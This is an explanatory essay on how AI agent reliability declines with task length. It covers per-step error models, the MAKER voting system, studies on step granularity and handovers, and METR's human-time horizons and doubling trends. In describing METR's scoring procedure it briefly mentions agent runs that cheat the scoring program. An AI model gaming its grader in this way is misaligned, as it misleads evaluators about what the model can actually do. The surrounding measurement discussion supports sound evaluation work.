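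The researchers plot success against an extension level, s, which they define in two ways. Under the first definition, s is the number of nested subgoals or decisions, so a task without branches has s = 1. Under the second, s is the number of tasks joined together, so three simple tasks done one after another have s = 3. An increase of one can mean an extra permission check in one setting and a whole extra task in another. Success on web tasks collapsed at very low values of s, while success on operating-system and database tasks lasted to higher values. Because the work added at each level differs so much, these results don't show that agents are less reliable on the web.

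The choice of starting tasks also affects the results. For websites and operating systems, Wang and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a baseline run. This confirms that the tasks are solvable, but an agent that succeeds once may not always succeed. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of two independent tasks, it will often pass both in the baseline run, but it will complete the joined task only 64% of the time. Someone who assumed that the agent always completed the short tasks would wrongly attribute the whole drop to length.

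The robot results are a better test of p^n because they include a measured success rate at the shortest length. The agent had to move coloured cubes with two robot arms, using four basic actions such as closing a gripper. It wrote a complete plan, which the simulator then carried out.

| Models | Shortest tasks | Second level | Third level | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 variants | 92.6% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
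| Claude 4 | 96.3% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 3.7% |

If every subtask were as risky as the shortest tasks, the GPT-5 agent's success rate would fall to 40.7% only after about 12 subtasks, and Claude's would fall to 25.9% only after about 36. The actual tasks had far fewer subtasks. The percentages match 27 attempts at each level, so the exact rates are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Wang and colleagues describe robot agents that succeed reliably at a single manipulation but fail completely when a task needs three in a row.

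A likely reason is that the subtasks affect one another. Stacking one cube can knock over another or block an arm's path, and an agent that writes the whole plan in advance can't see this happen and adjust. The required length of a joined task can include extra actions to check for such problems, but counting those actions doesn't make the original subtasks independent.

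## Experiments that change how much work one step contains

A researcher could have the robot agents write one action at a time, seeing each result before writing the next, instead of writing a whole plan in advance. This would change the number of steps, but also what information the model sees and how much work it does in each call. If the hazard per action were constant, dividing the same actions into larger or smaller groups would leave the success rate unchanged. If the success rate does change, step size affects how many errors the agents make as well as how those errors are counted.

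### Running totals

Sinha and colleagues vary the amount of work in each turn of the running-total task. In each turn, the model receives K words from the list and replies with the new total. One step is looking up one number and adding it, so the length of the task is the number of turns times K. The prompt contains the plan and all the necessary facts, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

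The basic test used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A 50% chance corresponds to an average error rate of about 4.5% per turn, far above the rate on the first turn, so the error rate must have risen.

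Earlier mistakes also lower accuracy per turn in models that don't reason first, as the experiment with artificial answers showed. Even very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were affected, though they were still almost perfect at turn 100 if all the earlier answers were correct. The effect weakened when the researchers deleted all but the most recent turns. Asking models to check their previous total first gave mixed results, because the checking used up space and introduced new errors.

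The value of p depends only on accuracy after a correct history, so errors that follow a mistake don't affect it. Sinha and colleagues also report accuracy averaged over all turns, including those after a mistake. An error rate calculated from this average would be too high for a model that does well until its first error and badly afterwards.

The researchers also tested the parts of a step separately. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, even over many turns. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Multiplying the success rates for looking up and adding would greatly overestimate the success rate of the combined step, because neither part includes remembering the total.

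### More words per turn

Without reasoning, all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models failed when K, the number of words per turn, rose from 1 to 2. If errors simply accumulated, a model that was right 99% of the time with one word would still be right 98% of the time with two. Some of the failures were format errors, in which Qwen3 models wrote their working in the space for the answer. This suggests that the models needed to write down an intermediate total and had nowhere else to put it. When they could reason first, all of them managed two words per turn, and at ten words the larger models lasted longer than the smaller ones.

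In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of words fixed and varied only K, the number of words per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse with few words per turn, apparently because it could not keep going for so many turns. Gemma3-12B did best with very few or very many words per turn and failed badly in between. No value of K was best for both models. We therefore can't predict a model's success at one K from its error rate per word at another, even though the words and the arithmetic are the same.

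At the other extreme, a model can receive all the words in a single turn. The researchers searched for the largest K at which each model was right at least 80% of the time.

| Model, with reasoning | Words in one turn | Implied error rate per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

If a step is a turn rather than a word, all four models have an error rate of about 20%, because the search stopped at 80% accuracy. The number of steps is also less clear than it looks, since a model can add a list of numbers in any order or in groups. A second version of the test had models multiply small matrices (grids of numbers), which is harder to do in parallel. Without reasoning, models could not multiply even two matrices.

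All these models date from 2025. Later models still do worse on longer tasks, though the evidence comes from other kinds of tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step scenes was about a fifth of its score on short ones, and its score fell least when it worked inside the Codex scaffold.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides command-line tasks into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, their overall success rates were 47% and 16%, so a modest difference per segment became a threefold difference per task. These rates agree with p^n, where p is the average pass rate per segment and n is the number of segments. This isn't evidence that every segment is equally risky, because the averages are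 geometric means, which give the overall success rate when multiplied out.

### One move per call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes MAKER, a system from Cognizant AI Lab that divides work into the smallest possible steps. It solves the Tower of Hanoi with a separate model call for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but not the rest of the history. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which the next call uses as its starting point.

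In the general version, each call makes m moves, so a puzzle of s moves has s/m subtasks. A single agent that writes the whole solution has m = s, and MAKER has m = 1. For each subtask, the system collects independent answers until one has k more votes than any other.

Suppose that each answer is right with probability p and that all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for a vote. The right answer then wins with probability

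p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.99, a single answer is wrong 1% of the time. Requiring a lead of two reduces this to about 0.01%, and requiring a lead of three reduces it to about one in a million. Since the puzzle with 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves, even that is not quite enough:

| Lead required | Chance of a perfect solution, 1% error rate per answer | 0.1% error rate per answer |
|---|---|---|
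| 2 | practically zero | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.9% |

One extra vote in the required lead makes up for a tenfold difference in the model's error rate. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle needs only slightly more voting.

### The cost of larger subtasks

Voting takes more answers when each answer contains many moves, because two answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly. MAKER's developers assume that the main rival to the right answer contains one particular wrong move and is otherwise correct. If each move is right with probability p, an answer of m moves is right with probability p^m and matches the rival with probability (1 − p)p^(m−1). These add up to p^(m−1), so the system needs an average of 1/p^(m−1) answers to get one vote for either.

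If c is the cost of producing one move, the expected cost of the whole puzzle is approximately

c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1)).

The factor 2p − 1 is the average amount by which one vote increases the right answer's lead. The number of moves per call matters mainly through p^−(m−1), which the table gives for p = 0.99. In the formula, the cost of a call is proportional to the number of moves in it. But the model also has to read the instructions and the position on every call, so the last column adds a fixed cost per call equal to the cost of one move.

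| Moves per call | Cost factor | With a fixed cost per call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 | about 23,000 |

One move per call is cheapest when there is no fixed cost. Adding a fixed cost raises the cheapest number to nine or ten moves per call, but very large subtasks remain infeasible in either case.

This calculation keeps p the same for every m, so it doesn't assume that a move becomes easier when a call contains fewer moves. The advantage of small steps comes entirely from voting, since short answers match often enough for the system to compare them. Dividing the work so finely in a system that doesn't vote would need some other justification.

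### The million-move run

The developers ran MAKER on the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Voting settled most moves in the first three rounds, but one move took 18 votes because the model kept proposing the same kinds of illegal move.

In tests before the run, the error rate per call stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. In the single-agent results, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong sooner with 12 disks than with 10. A call in MAKER receives only the current position, so the length of the puzzle has little way to affect it. The hazard in the Tower of Hanoi is therefore close to constant when a step is one call with a fresh context, but not when a step is one move in a long answer.

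Voting also requires that different answers to the same step rarely share an error. The developers ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that went wrong both times. This is weak evidence, because at an error rate near one in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors, and the sample could easily miss a few unusually hard steps. The full run did contain such steps, and the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, especially when a program repaired badly formatted replies instead of rejecting them.

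MAKER therefore discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The error rate rose from around 0.1% to about 10% beyond roughly 700 tokens. In many cases, the extra length was probably a symptom of an earlier mistake. In one example, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg, found several legal moves where there should have been one, and went back and forth until it ran out of tokens. Discarding such replies improves p, but p is then the success rate among replies that pass the filter.

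A step in MAKER also contains more work than a step for a single agent. A single agent writes only a list of moves, while a MAKER call has to write the move and the new position of all 20 disks. A mistake in copying the position counts as an error even if the move is right. The two error rates therefore measure different work, although both are "per move".

The run doesn't show how much of the success was due to small steps, because the prompt contained the full strategy, the system also used voting and filtering, and the developers did not repeat the run with 10 or 100 moves per call. They also take the definition of a step as given, and require only that each step be small enough that the model is likely to get the right answer and no wrong answer is more likely. The rules of the Tower of Hanoi define such a step. For multiplication, the developers had models break the problem into smaller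 parts themselves and vote on how to do it. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

### The best number of reasoning steps

In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy rises and then falls as a model that reasons in writing uses more steps, so smaller steps do not always reduce errors. They trained small models to add lists of numbers and controlled how many additions each step contained. To add seven numbers, for example, a model could write six steps with one addition each or two steps with three additions each. After each step, it wrote out the remaining problem.

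One model produced these results on problems with 24 additions. The last column divides the total hazard equally among the additions.

| Steps | Additions per step | Accuracy | Implied error rate per step | Implied error rate per addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 5 | 96% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 95% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 3 | 94% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 2 | 89% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 24 | 1 | 68% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

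If every addition carried the same risk of error, accuracy would be the same in every row. But the model was about nine times as likely to make an error on each addition when it did only one per step. The smallest steps also did not have the lowest error rate per step.

Wu and colleagues explain this by dividing each step into two parts. The model first has to pick out the next piece of the problem, which goes wrong with probability σ, and then solve that piece, which goes wrong with probability E. Apart from a constant factor, accuracy over N steps is

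[(1 − σ)(1 − E)]^N.

Larger pieces are harder to solve, so E falls as N grows. But σ depends on the length of the whole problem, not the size of the piece, so each additional step adds the same risk of copying the wrong numbers. In the simplest version of the theory, E is the number of additions in a step divided by M, a measure of the model's ability. Suppose a problem has 24 additions, σ is 1% and M is 40. The formula gives 40% accuracy with one step, 50% with five and 43% with 24. If M is 80 instead, accuracy is highest with two steps.

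The theory predicts that stronger models need fewer steps and that longer problems need more. Both predictions held in the addition experiments. A model rewarded only for correct answers also shifted toward the five-step solutions that worked best. In another test, a six-layer model trained only on solutions of the best length did better than a nine-layer model trained on a mixture of lengths.

The evidence from ordinary language models is less direct. On 30 hard competition problems, the best solutions averaged 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter one. The researchers asked for solutions of varied length but did not fix the content of each step. Some solutions may have been long because the model was already failing to solve the problem. With 60 solutions per problem spread over many lengths, some of the apparently best lengths could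 also be due to chance.

Other theories predict the same curve. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also derives a best length that is shorter for stronger models, and criticises Wu and colleagues for relying on particular assumptions about how error grows with difficulty. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the decline to limits on attention, not to the difficulty of individual steps. Finding a best length therefore doesn't establish what causes it. The addition experiments are also a limited guide to ordinary language models, because they used tiny models that had learned to write steps in one exact format.

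### The cost of a handover

Choosing the next piece of work involves a small handover from one step to the next. The handover is larger when separate agents carry out the steps, because the new agent knows only what the previous one passes on. Anchan and Sen (2026) weigh this loss of information against the benefit of a fresh context in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*.

In their model, the hazard per step rises as text accumulates. Let d be the amount by which each step raises the hazard of the next, and let h be the extra hazard from one handover. If every agent does m steps before handing over, the accumulated text costs about dm/2 per step and the handovers cost h/m per step. The total is lowest when these are equal, at

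m = √(2h/d).

Their example is an agent checking a ledger of transactions, with h = 0.02 and d = 0.002, which makes the best m about 4.5. The table applies their formula to a ledger of 100 transactions and includes the errors that a fresh agent would make anyway.

| Transactions per agent | Handovers | Chance that the whole ledger is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 5% |
| 5 | 19 | 16% |
| 10 | 9 | 12% |
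| 20 | 4 | 5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.002% |

The best step size depends on how much each handover loses and how accuracy changes with the amount of text, and p^n includes neither. If handovers lost nothing, one transaction per agent would be best and would succeed 35% of the time. A single agent would be best if accuracy did not depend on the amount of text, since handovers would then bring no benefit.

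Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Some transactions cancelled an earlier one and identified it only by number, so an agent needed either the earlier text or a good note about it. The researchers measured how errors rose with context length and how much each handover reduced performance, then used these measurements to predict that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would start to beat a single agent at about 10 transactions. The chain did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rates were within 9 percentage points of the predictions. This is good evidence for the trade-off on this task, but the researchers did not test lengths below 10 or the formula for the best m.

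Their preliminary experiment shows that whether the hazard rises depends on what counts as an error. They gave the same model arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5% and 6% at every length, but the share of replies that failed to put the answer in the required form rose from zero to 25.5%. The measured error rate per problem would therefore stay roughly constant if a person graded the answers, but rise steeply if they were graded by a program that needs the right format.

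MAKER could use a million tiny steps because its handovers lost almost no information. The next call needs only the positions of the 20 disks and the previous move. A one-in-a-million chance of failure at each of a million handovers would limit the success rate to 37%, however reliable the voting. A half-finished program or a legal negotiation has no comparably short and complete description.

### When smaller steps help

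Smaller steps work best when each one needs little context and the system can check its result before the next begins. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a phone agent that assigns planning, deciding and tapping to separate agents. Removing this division lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points on one set of tasks. On short tasks that fit on a single screen, the division made no significant difference, probably because there was little irrelevant context to remove.

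*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to changing only how much work each piece contains. Each of 40 invoices required five decisions about value-added tax, including which country's rules applied, what the rate was and whether the buyer or the seller had to pay. Santos kept the model, tools and checks the same and divided the five decisions among one, two, three or five workers, each a model call with its own instructions and a limited view of the case.

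| Workers | Accuracy | Implied error rate per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 83% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 83% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 77% | 5.1% |

Every row has five decisions, so the differences in the implied error rate come from how the work was divided. A single worker's first error tended to be in choosing the country. With five workers, the first error was more often in the last decision, which depends on all the others. The advantage of two or three workers over five did not meet the standard Santos set in advance. A single agent with the same token budget as the pair of workers also came within 6.5 percentage points of the pair, a gap that chance could explain. The pattern is consistent with a trade-off between long contexts and handovers, but 40 invoices are too few to confirm it.

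Santos then introduced faults on purpose. When a worker timed out or a tool stopped working, accuracy held up however finely the work was divided, because the system could detect the fault and try again. But a false record in the correct format passed the checks and lowered accuracy for every division, most of all where the work was most finely divided. *OrchestraBench* (2026) found a similar contrast with Claude models. Tool faults did not spread to later stages, but errors of meaning spread further as the chain grew, from an average of 0.93 stages in a chain of three to 4.67 in a chain of seven. A worker that receives only the previous worker's record has little to check it against.

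## Human completion time as a measure of length

In all these experiments, someone had to divide the work into pieces before counting them. Human completion time avoids this because a clock can measure a whole task. METR uses human completion time to measure AI agents' time horizons, usually at a 50% success rate.

METR's motive resembles the reasoning behind the per-step error model. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often seem to struggle more to string together long sequences of actions than to carry out individual steps.

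### Advantages over other units

Human completion time doesn't depend on the agent, its scaffold or its tools. If a person takes ten minutes to rename the 50 photographs in the earlier example, the task is ten minutes long whether an agent uses 200 mouse and keyboard actions or a short script.

The unit also covers a very wide range. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used tasks that take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. These are some examples:

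| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster | 8 hours |

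Human time is also easy to interpret. A manager may have no idea what 200 tool calls involve, but can picture an afternoon's work.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This is largely because they take fewer actions, since they look up less and often write a program in one go. But an agent stuck in a loop could run for hours on a task that takes a person ten minutes. Neither the agent's running time nor its number of steps affects the length of the task.

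When tasks are joined, their completion times add, as the per-step error model requires. But METR doesn't count every set of joined tasks as one long task. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could easily share the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand.

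The per-step error model treats 1,000 separate one-hour problems the same as a single 1,000-hour project. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of getting each hour of work right and has to get every hour right, it succeeds 37% of the time in both cases. METR's results come from coherent projects, so they don't show whether the same error rate per minute would apply to a string of unrelated short tasks.

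### Timing people and fitting a curve

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mainly from three collections: 66 single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks lasting one minute to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research tasks, each counted as eight hours long. A program scores every attempt. The baseliners, the people paid to attempt the tasks while being timed, were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. METR generally gives baseliners the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

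The researchers used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. Nearly all attempts at the single-step tasks succeeded, but only 286 of the 558 attempts at longer tasks did, an average of three or four successes per longer task attempted. The researchers estimated the human time for 21 tasks that had no timed attempts. METR's current task set also uses estimates or testers' times where it has no reliable baselines.

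When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to unusually slow attempts than the ordinary (arithmetic) mean does. The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the arithmetic mean is two and a half.

The geometric means of completion times for separate tasks don't generally add up to the time needed for all of them. Suppose one person takes one hour on task A and four hours on task B, while another takes four hours on A and one on B. Each task has a geometric mean of two hours, which gives a total of four, but both people need five hours for the pair. Arithmetic means would give the right total.

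Each agent then attempts every task several times, about eight in the 2025 study and six in METR's current procedure. Every run counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a continuous score, a run usually succeeds if it reaches the target METR set for the baseliners. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

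P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, so the probability is 50%. With natural logarithms, the formula equals 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), so an agent with a 60-minute horizon completes 15-minute tasks 80% of the time if β is 1 and 94% of the time if β is 2. The formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found almost no rise in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes.

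### From minutes to an error rate

The logistic curve doesn't divide a task into steps, but Forethought's half-life essay, by the philosopher Toby Ord, in effect treats each minute of human work as a step with a constant risk of failure. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. If the half-life is 60 minutes, the probability p of getting through one minute's work satisfies p^60 = 0.5, so p = 0.5^(1/60), or about 0.9885, and the error rate is 1.15% per human minute.

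Ord uses this model to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both days.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first results in March 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant hazard would imply an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but METR reported 15 minutes.

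That comparison is a weak test because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 study, explained for METR in January 2026 that a curve with two parameters cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. If an agent improves on hard tasks, the fitted curve can become flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the agent does as well on easy tasks as before.

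Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concludes that the hazard probably falls as a task continues. Agents would then do better than a constant hazard predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

The Weibull curve, S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^K), allows for this. λ sets the time scale, and the hazard is constant if K is 1 and falls over time if K is below 1. The Weibull curve that passes through Claude's two reported horizons has a K of about 0.83. Its hazard falls from about 2% per human minute at one minute to about 1% at an hour, so no single error rate per minute describes the agent. As with tool calls, a falling hazard may only mean that the results combine different kinds of tasks.

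The table compares three curves that all have a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The logistic and Weibull curves also match the reported 80% horizon.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's logistic curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 51 seconds | 38 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 50% | 59 minutes | 59 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 20% | 137 minutes | 232 minutes | 163 minutes |

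The curves differ most at high success rates, which matter most for work that has to be reliable. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of design mistakes, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero.

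### The effect of context and skill

The length of a task depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the repository's maintainers on a small set of real issues from METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who already knew the code. AI agents did worse than expected from the maintainers' times, but their results were consistent with the contractors' times.

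Using contractors' completion times makes sense because an agent also starts without knowing the project. METR advises readers to read a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer, and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need.

The choice of group has a large effect on the error rate. A half-life of 60 contractor minutes is 12 maintainer minutes if contractors take 5 times as long, and just over 3 if they take 18 times as long. The same agent's error rate would be 1.15% per contractor minute and between 5.6% and 19% per maintainer minute. If the ratio between the two groups were fixed, either unit would give the same predictions. Because it varies, two tasks that are equally long for contractors may differ greatly in length for maintainers.

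People with similar context also differ in skill. Kwa points out that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners. If they needed half the time on every task, measuring with their times would halve every agent's horizon.

### Averages and failed attempts

Kwa estimates that using arithmetic instead of geometric means would raise the average human times by about 25%. This gap gives a rough idea of how much people's times differ. If the times are lognormally distributed (their logarithms form a bell curve), it implies that a typical person is faster or slower than the average by a factor of about 1.9.

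METR also leaves failed attempts out of the human times. Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, in 2 hours and 4.5 hours, and the others give up after 6 hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3 hours. But if the two who gave up would have needed more than 6 hours, the median time for all four is above 4.5 hours. Their times are censored, as an agent's is when a benchmark cuts off its run.

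Kwa leaves out failed attempts because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. Treating those failures as very slow attempts could make tasks look too long. But leaving out every failure could make hard tasks look too short, because the people who finish them are likely to be unusually good at them.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) measured how much these choices matter by recalculating the horizons with uncertain human times. Taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 60-minute horizon could then be from 26 to 138 minutes.

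Random errors in the human times had a much smaller effect. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in each task's human time, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%. Random errors make some times too high and others too low, so they tend to cancel out in a fit to many tasks, unlike an error shared by all the tasks.

### Why the doubling time is more stable

METR's best-known result is the seven-month doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues calculated from models released between 2019 and 2025. In ErnestScribbler's recalculations, doubling times changed by less than 10%, even when the horizons changed by much more.

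If every human time is too low by a factor of two, so is every agent's horizon. Correcting this changes growth from 10 to 40 minutes into growth from 20 to 80 minutes, which is still two doublings. The error doesn't affect the doubling time, just as a fixed conversion between units doesn't affect the predictions of p^n.

An error in human completion times changes the estimated doubling time if the error varies with task length. Such an error could arise if stronger baseliners attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks, but average baseliners would need 16 hours for tasks recorded as eight hours, and the error grows smoothly in between. Horizons would then have grown faster than METR's figures show, and a doubling time of 7 months would become about 6.3 months. The correction is small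 because eight hours is almost nine doublings from one minute, and the error adds only one more.

Over a shorter range, the effect can be much larger. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with SWE-bench Verified, a filtered version of SWE-bench that includes estimates of human time. Horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for the same period on METR's own tasks. A possible reason is that the estimates were meant for maintainers who know the code, and might understate a contractor's time more for easy tasks than for hard ones. This would make the range of task lengths look wider than it is, so the same improvement in AI would count as more doublings.

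### Longer tasks and the November 2026 update

As agents improved, METR began to run out of tasks hard enough to measure them. In January, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty for recent models, but estimates for newer models soon became uncertain again. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the hazard is constant, the model's error rate could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.2% per human minute.

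Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. By May, METR was warning that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week,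 and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold if they doubled every seven months.

The table converts some of the reported horizons into error rates, assuming a constant hazard rate and a 40-hour week. The horizons come from different versions of METR's task set, so small differences between them mean little.

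| Model | 50% horizon | Implied error rate per human minute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 1.2% |
| o3 | 110 minutes | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 0.24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 0.10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | 0.03% |

Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new task set are estimates. Timing several experts for a week each on every task would be very expensive, but without timed attempts, METR is less likely to notice that it has misjudged the longest tasks. Kwa had already passed on a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks lacked baselines and that an error in their estimated lengths could therefore distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

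The possible error in the doubling time is large when the range of horizons is short. Suppose the best horizon rises from 5 to 40 hours in 10.8 months, doubling every 3.6 months. If the tasks estimated at 40 hours really take people 20 hours, and the 5-hour estimates are correct, the horizon has doubled only twice and the doubling time is 5.4 months. If those tasks really take 80 hours, the horizon has doubled four times and the doubling time is 2.7 months.

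Some of the new tasks depend on judgment, so a program can't easily score them. In one, models designed AI evaluations and METR's staff rated the results. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a rating of "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Ratings like these can show improvement, but measuring a time horizon requires a rule for what counts as success. Changing that rule would change an agent's success rate, and therefore its error rate per minute, even if the human time stayed the same.

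## Where human time and difficulty for AI agents part

A time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI agents. This may not hold, because what slows people down isn't always what makes agents fail. AI difficulty is how hard a task is for AI systems, judged by which of them succeed at it. It can be high for a task that takes a person one minute and low for one that takes weeks.

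### Why the two can differ

Some tasks take people a long time because they involve a lot of typing, but for a model, producing the text is a small part of the problem. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026), a forum post, cites a test by the research institute Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer weeks, while the model's horizon on METR's tasks was about 12 hours. If a line has 40 characters and a person types 200 characters per minute, typing 16,000 lines takes 53 hours, even with no time for thought.

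People also spend time reading and remembering. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin, 2026) cites an appendix in which Kwa and colleagues describe recordings of 50 timed attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things a language model usually knows, such as how to forward a network port.

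Other tasks are short for people because perception is easy for them. A person can click a small button in a second, but an agent working from screenshots may miss it repeatedly. Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Background knowledge can also make a task short for people. A programmer may fix a bug in five minutes because she remembers why a colleague wrote a strange line of code, while an agent new to the project has to work out the reason.

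Repetition can make a task long without making it much harder. A person who takes one minute to enter each of 600 receipts into a spreadsheet needs ten hours, and that could be true whether the receipts are text files in a standard format or crumpled photographs. An agent can handle all the text files with one script, as in the file-renaming example. With the photographs, an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per receipt would get all 600 right only 55% of the time.

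Missing feedback can make even a short task hard. A programmer can run tests to see whether a repair works, but there is no comparable way to check whether a judgment about an argument is sound. Newsroom America reports that models in METR's November 2026 update did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is harder to do when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. An agent may therefore have had less useful training for such a task, and may also be less likely to notice a mistake while doing it.

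### Inferring difficulty from 26 AI systems

Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to examine how closely a task's difficulty for AI follows the time humans take to complete it. They analyzed the results of 26 AI systems, the latest being Claude Mythos, on 228 software tasks, using item-response theory. Test designers use this method to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers.

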